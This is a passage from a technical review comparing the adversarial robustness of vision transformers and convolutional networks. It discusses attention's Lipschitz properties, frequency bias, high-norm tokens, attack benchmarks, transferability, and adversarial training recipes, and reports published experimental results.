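If the correct class leads another by a margin m, and the difference between their scores has Lipschitz constant K, then no change to the input smaller than m/K can reverse their order. A small K would therefore guarantee robustness. A stack of convolutional layers with the usual activation functions has a finite Lipschitz constant, no larger than the product of the layers' norms. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

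Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. The output for token i is f_i = Σ_j P_ij x_j, where the weights P_ij are a softmax over the logits a·x_i·x_j, and a is a learned constant. At x_i = 0 all the logits are 0, so the N tokens get equal weight, and the slope is

∂f_i/∂x_i = a · Var(x) + 1/N

where Var(x) is the variance of the tokens. Suppose that a = 1 and the other tokens are split evenly between +10 and −10. The slope is then about 100, so moving x_i from 0 to 0.01 moves the output from 0 to about 1. With tokens at +100 and −100 the slope is about 10,000. Tokens can be as far apart as one likes, so no single K covers every case.

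This theorem does not show that ViTs are less robust on real images, because pixel values are bounded and, as Kim and colleagues note, attention is Lipschitz on a bounded set of inputs. ViTs also normalise each token before attention, which limits how far apart the tokens can be. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that on bounded inputs the Lipschitz constant grows at most like the square root of the number of tokens, and that attention is far smoother than this worst case on some inputs. Attention lacks a global bound because it multiplies large tokens together, not because of the softmax. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the softmax's own constant is 1/2, and attention scores from three sizes of ViT stayed below that limit. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still describes attention as locally but not globally Lipschitz.

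The finite bound for convolutional networks doesn't help much either. If 50 layers each have a norm of 2, the bound is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, which is too large to rule out any useful attack. Adversarial vulnerability depends on how sharply a network's output changes near actual images.

Yudin and colleagues tested this by adding a training penalty that pushes attention away from its most sensitive range. When they trained ViT-B on CIFAR-100 with this penalty, the whole network became considerably less sensitive near test images. Robust accuracy under a four-step PGD attack with a limit of 4/255 rose from 13.1% to 18.9%, while clean accuracy fell by about two points. Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, robust accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%, even with a smaller limit of 2/255. The sensitivity of attention thus has some effect on robustness, but reducing it still left the network with almost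 no robustness to AutoAttack.

### Occluded and shuffled images

Naseer and colleagues tested how well networks classify images with missing parts. They divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into a 14 by 14 grid and blacked out randomly chosen squares. With half the squares gone, DeiT-S was right 70% of the time and ResNet-50 was right 0.1% of the time, which is no better than guessing. DeiT-B was still right 37% of the time with 90% of the squares gone. They also shrank each image to 128 pixels and put it in one corner of a black 224-pixel frame. DeiT-S averaged 62.9% accuracy over the four corners, and ResNet-50 averaged 5.4%.

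The grid favoured the transformers because its squares matched their input patches exactly. An intact patch produces the same token as before, whereas convolutional filters also respond to the artificial edges around every black square. The team therefore shifted the grid and, in a further test, removed individual pixels. The transformers kept their lead in both tests, although ViT-L lost considerable accuracy when the grid moved. With much larger squares, the gap between the two families narrowed considerably.

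Training is a more serious confound. DeiT's recipe includes random erasing, which blanks out rectangles, and CutMix, which pastes in pieces of other images, so DeiT was trained on damaged images and the ResNet-50 was not. The same paper partly controls for this by comparing DeiT models trained without augmentation on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset with its natural textures replaced, with a ResNet-50 trained on the same images. DeiT still handled occlusion better, so the architecture probably accounts for part of the advantage. A comparison with ConvNeXt, which came out a year later and uses a modern training recipe, would be more informative.

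Even if architecture matters, global attention may not be the reason. Swin, which uses windowed attention, also beat ResNet-50 on occluded images. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) restricted a ViT's attention to neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 tokens and trained it on CIFAR-100. Both versions made fewer errors than a ViT with global attention over an 8 by 8 grid. Park and Kim conclude that attention helps mainly because its weights depend on the image, and that long-range connections make training harder.

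Naseer and colleagues also cut images into squares and shuffled them. DeiT models kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks, and did best when the squares matched their input patches, since shuffling then changed the order of the patches but not their contents. A DeiT without position embeddings was even less affected, as expected, because attention itself does not depend on patch order. But among the models trained on Stylized ImageNet, DeiT lost about as much accuracy from shuffling as ResNet-50. How well a network tolerates shuffling therefore seems to depend on which image features it has learned to use, and not only on whether it has attention.

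None of these images was adversarial. A network that tolerates a black square, which only removes evidence, can still be vulnerable to an attacker's patch, which adds misleading evidence.

### Fine detail, shape and texture

An image can be separated into low spatial frequencies, which carry broad areas of light and colour, and high spatial frequencies, which carry edges and fine texture. Averaging over neighbouring positions removes high frequencies. For example, values that alternate between +1 and −1 average to 0, while a constant value of 1 stays at 1. Attention also computes averages with positive weights, which suggests that it smooths its input.

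Using ImageNet, Park and Kim compared the strength of high and low frequencies before and after each layer. Attention layers almost always reduced the share of high frequencies, except early in the network, where they increased it. The small two-layer networks between the attention layers also increased the share, as did the convolutions in a ResNet. Attention generally had the same smoothing effect in Swin as in ViT. When they added random noise confined to one band of frequencies at a time, ResNet lost more accuracy from high-frequency noise and ViT from low-frequency noise.

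Two other papers found the same pattern by filtering the images. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), removing high frequencies hurt convolutional networks more than it hurt ViTs. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) reports that ViT-B did better than ResNet on images with only low frequencies and worse on images with only high frequencies. Swin and ConViT did better than ViT-B on high frequencies, so the difference again depends on the transformer's design.

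Smoothing seems to be a strong tendency of trained ViTs rather than a limit on every attention layer. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) argues that attention can act only as a low-pass filter, and that the other parts of a ViT merely slow the loss of detail. But in Cordonnier's construction, different heads select different pixels, and the layer can add their outputs with opposite signs, which is how a convolution detects an edge. The early layers that Park and Kim measured also amplified high frequencies.

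Park and Kim infer from the frequency results that ViTs rely more on shape and convolutional networks more on texture. The standard test of this uses images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape, among those that follow either shape or texture. Naseer and colleagues found a higher shape bias in DeiT-S than in ResNet-50 when both were trained on ordinary ImageNet.

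Training can shift a ViT a long way toward either shape or texture, however, so the architecture itself has at most a mild bias. DeiT-S had a shape bias of 0.93 after training on Stylized ImageNet, but it classified only 52.5% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. When it was also trained to imitate a shape-biased convolutional network, its ordinary output had a shape bias of 0.39 and an accuracy of 75.3%. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021), ViTs trained only on images with shuffled or otherwise altered patches had a stronger texture bias than an ordinary ViT.

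Shuffling patches destroys an object's outline, so DeiT's accuracy on shuffled images suggests that it can often classify a picture from the contents of separate patches. This also fits poorly with the idea that ViTs depend on overall shape. A stronger shape bias did not make the networks more robust either. On a benchmark of common corruptions such as noise and fog, where lower scores are better, DeiT-S scored 54.6 with its usual training and 84.0 after training on Stylized ImageNet, which strengthens shape bias. Part of that gap may come from augmentation, which only the usual training included.

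### High-norm tokens and registers

In some ViTs, a few patch tokens have a much larger norm (vector length) than the others. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found these tokens mostly in uninformative background areas. They concluded that the network discards the little information in these patches and reuses their tokens for internal computation. When they added registers, extra input tokens that correspond to no part of the image, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared and the attention maps became smoother.

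*Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) summarizes their evidence for this account. In a 40-layer DINOv2 model, the outliers were tokens with a norm above 150, and their patches closely resembled the neighbouring ones. The researchers reconstructed the underlying pixels less accurately from these tokens than from ordinary ones, but the tokens held more information about the whole image. The outliers appeared mainly in the largest models.

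*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to particular neurons and edits those neurons' activations to remove the outliers, without retraining. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares several architectures and counts the top 2% of norms in each model as outliers. Every model has outliers by that definition, so finding them does not show that a model has the problem Darcet and colleagues described.

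Researchers also disagree about what the tokens contain. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) separates the tokens' activations into simpler features and uses a vision-language model to describe the patches that activate each feature most. Features from registers fell into meaningful categories, while those from high-norm tokens mostly concerned background and texture. This is hard to reconcile with Darcet's view that high-norm tokens store global information. The method may partly explain the result, because high-norm tokens sit over background patches, and a description of those patches will mention background whatever the token holds. A second analysis using CLIP gave similar results, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

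*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studies massive activations, which are single numbers within a representation that are far larger than the rest. They are different from high-norm patch tokens, and they appear in a ResNet-18 as well as in transformers. In a small ViT, 39.8% of predictions stayed the same under an adversarial attack. Setting the four largest activations to zero reduced this to 21.9%, while zeroing four random ones left it at 38.8%. Zeroing the four largest also cut clean accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, so some of the lost stability may simply come from damaging the network. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that very large internal values are always a weakness.

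### Dilution or amplification

The way attention works supports two opposite predictions about the effect of a disturbance in one part of an image. The first is that global averaging dilutes it. If attention is close to uniform, one altered token out of 197 makes up about 0.5% of each average. Averaging also suppresses random noise, shrinking independent errors in the tokens by a factor of √197, or about 14. The results on occlusion and high-frequency noise fit this prediction.

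The second prediction is that attention amplifies the disturbance. An attacker who raises the altered token's logit from 0 to 8 gives that token 94% of the weight in the average, and can do this for many queries at once if the token's key matches them all. One layer can then carry the change to every other token, including the class token, while an early convolutional layer would confine it to the surrounding pixels. Averaging offers less protection here because an attacker chooses changes that reinforce each other instead of cancelling out.

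Whether attention dilutes or amplifies an attack should depend on how much control the attacker has over the attention weights. A perturbation limited to 4/255 per colour value can alter every token, but only slightly. An attacker who can rewrite a whole patch has much more freedom to make its key match the queries. A ViT should withstand such a patch better than a comparable convolutional network if attention dilutes the patch's effect, and worse if attention amplifies it.

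## Small changes to the whole image in ordinarily trained networks

An attacker who can change every pixel, but only slightly, has little control over any single attention weight. In 2021, several research groups tested whether this makes vision transformers harder to fool than convolutional networks. Some found transformers clearly more robust, while others found that both kinds of network failed completely.

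Differences in perturbation size explain most of the conflicting results. At limits well below 1/255, ViTs usually kept more of their accuracy than ResNets. At 8/255, strong attacks reduced the accuracy of every undefended network to zero or close to it. It is harder to tell how much of the ViTs' lead at small limits comes from architecture, because the networks were also trained differently.

### Evidence that transformers are more robust

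Shao and colleagues attacked publicly available networks, each trained as its designers had chosen, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The smallest limit on the change to each pixel value was 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. At that limit, robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 55.4% for ViT-S/16 and 28.2% for a ResNet-50 variant. Under AutoAttack, it was 48.1% and 13.2%, respectively. At a limit of 0.01, about 2.6/255, AutoAttack reduced every network's robust accuracy to below 1%.

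The team also measured certified robustness, which does not depend on how good an attack is. They added random noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, cleaned each copy with a denoising network and let the classifier vote. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most frequent answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, then no change of Euclidean length below

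R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the winner. At R = 0.5, certified accuracy was 39.7% for ViT-S/16, 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S and 26.8% for ResNet-50. The certificate covers the classifier together with its denoiser, however, and the team found the denoiser harder to train for ResNets.

Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*. The table gives the share of images that three of their networks misclassified under 20 steps of PGD.

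| Limit | ViT-B/16, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | ResNet-50, ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.3% | 14.4% | 7.0% |
| 0.1/255 | 22.6% | 29.2% | 35.8% |
| 0.3/255 | 63.6% | 68.3% | 86.3% |
| 0.5/255 | 86.5% | 87.1% | 97.9% |
| 1/255 | 97.5% | 96.8% | 99.5% |
| 3/255 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 100% |

The gap is widest at 0.3/255 and almost gone at 1/255. The transformers were also harder to fool with an attack that uses only the predicted class, which needed a perturbation of length 3.98 for ViT-B/16 and 1.74 for ResNet-50. But Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W), which uses gradients to search for the shortest successful perturbation, found much shorter perturbations and a much smaller difference between the two networks, with lengths of 0.47 for ViT-B/16 and 0.37 for ResNet-50.

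Both teams attribute the lead to spatial frequency, which fits the preferences these networks show on clean images. Shao and colleagues ran PGD, then removed some frequencies from the perturbation before adding it to the image. With only high frequencies left, at a limit of 0.01, ViT-B/16 classified 33.4% of images correctly and the ResNet-50 variant 3.3%. With only the lowest frequencies left, the figures were 55.8% and 59.0%. A ViT that took its patches from a ResNet's feature maps scored 7.3% on the high frequencies and 79.0% on the low ones, so a convolutional first stage was enough to bring back the convolutional pattern.

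However, the low-frequency filter kept about 2% of the frequency components and the high-frequency filter about 73%, which left much less of the attack in the low-frequency test. The experiment also filtered the perturbation only after PGD had computed it, so it does not measure how well a network would withstand an attack designed for low frequencies.

Benz and colleagues offer a second explanation, that translation equivariance makes a network easier to fool because a network that detects a pattern anywhere gives an attacker many places to put it. They trained small networks to tell apart two images, one with a vertical stripe in the centre and one with a horizontal stripe. Fooling the convolutional network took a perturbation of length 12.6, compared with 25.1 for a fully connected network and 27.8 for a ViT. The perturbation for the convolutional network repeated the wrong stripe all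 over the image, while the one for the fully connected network had a single stripe in the middle. The explanation is plausible, but an experiment with two training images can only illustrate it, and the researchers call the link vague.

### Evidence that the two families are equally vulnerable

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, concluded that ViTs provide no additional security. They attacked ViTs, BiT models and ordinary ResNets, and PGD reduced the accuracy of all seven networks on ImageNet to 0%. They limited changes to 0.062, or about 16/255, which is 62 times the smallest limit that Shao and colleagues used. The two papers hardly contradict each other, because Shao's networks had already failed at a sixth of Mahmood's limit. Mahmood's test cannot rank the networks, since they all scored zero, but it does show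 that the ViTs' lead gives no protection against an attacker who can make changes of that size.

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) used a much smaller limit of one grey level, or 1/255. They compared ViTs with BiT ResNets pre-trained on the same data, repeating the comparison for three datasets. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, the transformers were more robust than ResNets of equal size, especially under PGD. After pre-training on ImageNet-21k, the ResNets did better under FGSM and the transformers did better under PGD. With the largest dataset, robustness to FGSM mostly followed model size. The team concluded that ViTs with enough pre-training data are at least as robust as ResNets, which is closer to Shao's position than to Mahmood's.

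The same paper tested shifts and rotations, which convolution's built-in constraints might help a network handle. For each image, the researchers searched 2,511 combinations of shift and rotation for one that caused an error. ViTs with 16-pixel patches were about as robust as comparable ResNets, and only those with 32-pixel patches were clearly less robust.

### RobustART and the attempt to align training

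*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compared 49 networks from 15 families, trained with the same data augmentation, learning-rate schedule and maximum of 100 epochs. Transformers still did better against adversarial noise. ViT, DeiT and ViTAE, a transformer with some convolutional properties, ranked highest on worst-case accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack. At a perturbation limit of 0.5/255, ViT-B/16 scored 22.3% on this measure and a wide 101-layer ResNet scored 9.6%. At 2/255, ViT-B/16 fell to 0.06%. Swin behaved more like the convolutional networks, which the team attributes to its local windows and shrinking grid.

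This is the best evidence from that period for a real architectural difference, but the training methods were not fully matched. The convolutional networks used the SGD optimiser, while the transformers used AdamW because training them with SGD fails. AdamW probably did not cause the transformers' lead, since switching ordinary ResNets to it made them less robust in most cases.

The shared training recipe is a bigger concern because it suited transformers badly. ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% accuracy on clean images, compared with 76.3% for ResNet-50. With a recipe tuned for transformers, its clean accuracy rose to 75.1% and its worst-case score fell to 18.7%. Some of the lead may therefore come from a poorly trained ViT, although most of it remained with the tuned recipe.

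Even within this benchmark, the ranking depended on the attack and the perturbation size. DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt, a ResNet variant, under PGD at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. ViT was more robust than ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM.

### How training and weak attacks can create a gap

Shao and colleagues' results show how much training alone can change robustness. The four networks below all use the ViT-B/16 architecture, except that the one trained with a teacher network has an extra token.

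| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT recipe, ImageNet only | 81.3% | 20.4% |
| DeiT recipe with a convolutional teacher | 81.8% | 42.7% |
| Pre-training on ImageNet-21k | 75.7% | 39.8% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation, ImageNet only | 76.7% | 59.8% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. The paper's headline comparison, 59.8% for ViTs against 16.7% for convolutional networks, is between a ViT trained this way and a VGG network trained without it. Mondal and Jagtap later attributed the same gap to adversarial training, which neither network had. The DeiT-B in the first row scored 20.4%, about the same as the 21.6% of SE-ResNet-50, a ResNet that also reweights its channels. The smaller DeiT-S scored 30.2%, still higher than every convolutional network, so choosing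 a different ViT shrinks the lead but does not always remove it.

The same experiments cast doubt on self-attention as the cause. Swin-S, which uses attention, scored 7.9% under AutoAttack at this limit, while MLP-Mixer-B/16, which has none, scored 34.5%. MLP-Mixer and ViT both use 16-pixel patches and mix globally on a fixed grid, while Swin and ConvNeXt start from 4-pixel patches and mix locally. Patch size or global mixing could matter more than attention weights that depend on the image, but these networks differ in too many ways to separate these effects.

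Differences in size and pre-training might also explain the result. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, ViT-S/16 had about twice as many parameters as the ResNet-50 variant and had been trained on ten times as many images. Size alone does not account for the result, because ViT-S/16 was more robust than the larger ViT-B/16, and VGG16, the largest of the three, was far less robust than either. Findings conflict on whether pre-training helps or harms robustness. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that more data improved it. Shao and colleagues found no benefit for ResNets pre-trained on up to 940 million images, and in RobustART pre-training on ImageNet-21k lowered the worst-case score in both families.

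A weak attack can make one network look much more robust than another even when a stronger attack defeats both. In Mahmood and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, FGSM left a large convolutional BiT model with 85.2% accuracy and ViT-L/16 with 56.3%, but PGD reduced them to 0.0% and 1.2%. PGD can also overstate robustness, and by different amounts for different networks. At the 0.001 limit, replacing it with AutoAttack lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 48.1% for ViT-S/16, from 40.0% to 7.9% for Swin-S, and from 42.4% to 15.9% for ConvNeXt-S.

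Shao and colleagues tested whether PGD had stopped too early on ViTs. With more steps, the loss levelled off at a much lower value for ViT-S/16 than for ResNet-18. This rules out stopping too early, but the attack could still have settled on a poor perturbation.

### Attacks on phase and magnitude

A comparison can also be biased if the attack happens to suit one family. Ordinary gradient attacks tend to put much of their perturbation into high frequencies, where convolutional networks are most sensitive. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, therefore designed attacks that could work in other ways. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. The magnitude M of each wave is its strength, and the phase φ determines where its crests fall. The attacked image is

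X′ = F⁻¹{ M · δ_mag · e^{i(φ + δ_phase)} } + δ_pixel

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. Each attack changed one of the three δ terms, raising the classification loss while keeping X′ close to the original. To compare attacks of different kinds, the researchers plotted success against peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the distortion is smaller. For pixel values between 0 and 1, a ratio of 40 decibels means a root-mean-square change of 0.01, and 50 decibels means about 0.003.

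The pixel attack worked best against ResNets, and the phase attack worked best against ViTs and Swin. At distortions large enough for most attacks to succeed, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to the pixel attack but more vulnerable to the phase and magnitude attacks. At very small distortions, above roughly 45 to 50 decibels, ViTs and DeiT-S withstood the phase and magnitude attacks about as well as the ResNets did, and all the transformers withstood the pixel attack better. DeiT-S, which had learned from a convolutional teacher, otherwise behaved more like a ResNet.

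The phase attack distorted mainly low frequencies in the transformers' images and high frequencies in ResNet-50's. Confining the attack to the highest frequencies made it stronger against ResNet-50 and much weaker against ViT-B. Kim and colleagues also combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of these mixtures to the class of the image that supplied the phases, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50. This difference helps explain why disturbing the phase hurts ViTs.

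These results also suggest that pixel attacks in other studies may have made ViTs look safer than they are. A pixel attack can change each pixel freely, so it can produce any image that a phase attack can. With a perfect search, it would do at least as well as the phase attack at the same distortion. It did worse on ViTs, so the search must have missed effective perturbations. The size of any such error in Shao and colleagues' figures is unknown, because Kim and colleagues measured total distortion, while Shao and colleagues limited the change to each value and used the more thorough AutoAttack.

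### Why adversarial examples transfer poorly

Perturbations computed on a convolutional network often fail on a vision transformer, and vice versa. When Benz and colleagues used a large perturbation limit of 16/255, perturbations made on ResNet-50 raised ViT-B/16's error rate from 9.3% to 17.7%, and those made on ViT-B/16 raised ResNet-50's from 7.0% to 31.7%. Attacks transferred much better within a family. Perturbations made on ResNet-18 fooled ResNet-50 on 81.6% of images, and those made on ViT-L/16 fooled ViT-B/16 on 90.9%.

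Mahmood and colleagues found the same asymmetry on ImageNet. Perturbations computed against a BiT model fooled ViT-L/16 on 11.8% of images, while those computed against ViT-L/16 fooled the BiT model on 34.3%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that transferred perturbations lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points in both directions, but their perturbations were only one grey level in size, and changes that small are unlikely to transfer well.

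A little calculus shows what poor transfer implies. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of two networks' losses with respect to the pixels. An FGSM perturbation made on network A is δ = ε · sign(g_A). For a small ε, it changes network B's loss by about

ε Σ_i sign(g_A,i) · g_B,i

If the two gradients have the same sign at every pixel, the sum equals ε Σ_i |g_B,i|, which is what a direct attack on B would achieve. If the signs are unrelated, positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Poor transfer therefore indicates that the gradients point in different directions. It doesn't show that g_B is small, so a network can resist perturbations computed on another network and still fail readily under perturbations computed on itself.

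The gradients disagree partly because of the differences in frequency. The patch grid is probably another reason, since Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that perturbations for ViTs line up with the patch borders, while those for ResNets are more irregular. Shao and colleagues suggest that perturbations made on ViTs transfer better because they depend less on fine patterns peculiar to one network, but they did not test this. Perturbations can also transfer poorly within a family. In Mahmood's experiments with two BiT models of different sizes, perturbations made on one model fooled the other on only 25% to 28% of ImageNet images.

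A ViT is harder to attack if the attacker has only a convolutional network on which to develop the attack. This protection disappears if the attacker can obtain another ViT. Mahmood and colleagues also tried to use the disagreement between the two kinds of network as a defence by combining a ViT with a BiT model, which is convolutional. The pair resisted attackers who lacked the weights, but an attack that used both networks' gradients together defeated it.

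### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have mostly strengthened the finding that convolutional networks and vision transformers fail in different ways. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and PGD reduced every network's accuracy to 0%. They then removed the high frequencies from the attacked images and gradually restored them.

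The attack did almost no harm to convolutional networks while only low frequencies were present. Their accuracy rose to around 40% and then fell to zero as the finer detail returned. With ViT-B, Swin-B and DeiT-B, the attack already lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies. Blurring an image should therefore remove more of an attack on a convolutional network than of an attack on a transformer. This agrees with Kim's results and weakens the inference from Shao's frequency experiment, because insensitivity to high frequencies gives little protection if the attack can use lower ones.

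The ranking on ImageNet may not hold for other images. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025), which covers only one medical task using skin-disease photographs, a ViT had the best accuracy on clean images but fell to 27.6% under attack, below ResNet-50 and VGG16. In a 2026 review, Mondal and Jagtap conclude that ViTs are as vulnerable as convolutional networks. They attribute early claims to the contrary to unfair comparisons, citing matched tests by Bai and colleagues. Their conclusion is fair for large perturbations, but unfair comparisons do not easily explain RobustART's results at 0.5/255. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the existing comparisons as largely empirical, with no account of how training produces the differences.

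The 2026 study of massive activations by Fahradyan and colleagues proposes a mechanism, but one that both families share. A neuron with the common ReLU activation switches on or off where w·x + b = 0, and the distance from a representation x to that boundary is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

One very large number in x can make this distance large for many neurons at once. The network then behaves like a linear function over a wider area around the image, so a small perturbation has fewer boundaries to cross. In a small ViT, setting the four largest activations to zero raised the number of nearby boundaries from 47.6 to 62.0. The proof covers fully connected networks with shortcuts, but not attention. In the experiments, large activations and robustness to AutoAttack appeared together during training in a ResNet-18 and two ViTs.

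The study does not compare the families' robustness directly, but it suggests two more possible confounds, training time and normalisation. Robustness can keep growing long after test accuracy levels off, so networks trained for different lengths of time may not be comparable. The researchers also removed batch normalisation, a standard part of ResNets, because earlier work had found that it prevents this late gain. They kept the transformers' layer normalisation, which did not prevent it. Normalisation might explain some of the gap between ResNets and ViTs, although ConvNeXt also uses layer normalisation and did no better than VGG16 under AutoAttack in Shao's tests.

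## The same attacks after adversarial training

Adversarial training nests one optimisation problem inside another. If f_θ is the network with weights θ, and δ is the perturbation, the training problem is

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

where E is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation looks for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with one to three steps of PGD before each update of the weights.

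Comparing adversarially trained networks is more informative than comparing undefended ones, partly because they do not all fail. ImageNet experiments usually set ε to 4/255, where undefended networks of both families have almost no robust accuracy left. After adversarial training, the networks discussed here have robust accuracies between about 25% and 62%, so they can be ranked. Ordinary training also does not reward robustness, so an undefended network's robustness is a by-product of choices made for other reasons. Adversarial training trains both families on the same explicit objective. Functions that depend on fragile patterns no longer fit the training data, and the comparison shows whether architecture still matters once those functions are penalised.

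### DeiT-S against ResNet-50

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that earlier studies had compared networks of different sizes with different training. They chose DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which have about 22 and 25 million parameters, and trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs (passes through the training set). On clean images, DeiT-S had an accuracy of 76.8% and ResNet-50 had 76.9%. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 0.001, accuracy fell to 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50. At a limit of 4/255, both scored 0%.

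The team then trained both networks adversarially, using one step of PGD at 4/255. DeiT-S failed at first, reaching only about 4% robust accuracy under five steps of PGD. It is usually trained with CutMix, RandAugment (which applies random distortions) and Mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels). These strong augmentations, combined with the adversarial perturbations, made the training images too hard to learn from. When the team gradually increased the augmentation strength over the first ten epochs, robust accuracy reached about 44%.

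Neither network did well with the other's recipe. With ResNet's optimiser and no strong augmentation, DeiT-S lost 6.6 percentage points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points of robust accuracy. ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW, the transformer's optimiser, and became unstable with strong augmentation.

One of the transformer's design choices did help ResNet-50. Its standard activation function, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. DeiT uses GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. Adversarial training uses slopes both to find perturbations and to update the weights, and earlier work had found that ReLU's sudden jump weakens it. Replacing ReLU with GELU closed the whole gap:

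| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

This is strong evidence against the idea that a transformer of this size must be more robust than a convolutional network. A smooth activation function has nothing to do with locality or attention, yet it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by nine points. The final networks shared only their size, training length, activation function and training attack, although Bai and colleagues call their training setup unified. Each network kept its own optimiser, learning-rate schedule and augmentation.

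Comparing DeiT-S with ResNet-50 cannot show which parts of an architecture affect robustness, because the two networks differ in attention, patch size, normalisation and how they reduce spatial resolution. Some of these differences could help robustness while others harm it by the same amount. The almost exact tie also depends on the training recipes, since better recipes could still improve both architectures.

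The paper's patch-attack comparison used networks without adversarial training. The attack pasted four textured patches over at most 10% of the image. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of the attacked images correctly, and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-S had trained with strong augmentation and ResNet-50 had not. Adding CutMix, which splices training images together, raised ResNet-50 to 49.1%, and adding RandAugment as well raised it to 52.4%. With all three of DeiT's augmentations, ResNet-50 scored 48.6%, close to DeiT-S. Training on spliced images therefore explains the transformer's lead against this attack, though not necessarily against patches designed to draw the transformer's attention.

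### How much the training recipe matters

Later attempts to improve adversarial training for transformers show how easily a training recipe can favour one family of models. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, worked mainly with CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a perturbation limit of 8/255. ViT-B learned nothing on either dataset without gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient vector longer than 1. Clipping raised its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 10%, the same as guessing, to 48.3% on CIFAR-10 and 64.2% on Imagenette. It made almost no difference to convolutional networks. Starting from weights pretrained to classify ordinary ImageNet images added about 16 points on average.

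Mo's team then compared Swin transformers, trained with the new recipe, with convolutional networks trained in the default way. The ranking depended on the dataset:

| Dataset and limit | Convolutional network | Swin |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet-50: 49.0% | Swin-T: 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide ResNet-50: 51.3% | Swin-S: 44.9% |
| Imagenette, 8/255 | ResNet-50: 61.0% | Swin-T: 71.8% |
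| Imagenette, 8/255 | Wide ResNet-50: 62.0% | Swin-S: 73.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wide ResNet-50: 38.1% | Swin-B: 38.6% |

Mo and colleagues suggest that transformers suit high-resolution images better than CIFAR-10's 32-pixel ones. That is plausible, but the training recipes were not matched, which could explain part of the ten-point lead on Imagenette.

In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) raised a transformer's AutoAttack score on ImageNet by 13 points by changing the training recipe and leaving the architecture as it was. Their main model was XCiT-S12, which has 26 million parameters and computes attention between feature channels instead of between patches. With the standard transformer recipe, it scored 28.7%, well below Bai's ResNet-50. Raising ε gradually over the first ten epochs brought the score to 29.4%. Removing the strong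 augmentation then raised it to 38.8%, and a tenfold increase in weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised it to 41.8%.

The new recipe also seems to have improved the inner maximisation. Attacks of only a few steps, like those used in training, worked better against the XCiT trained with the new recipe than against the one trained with the standard recipe, so the first network trained on stronger examples.

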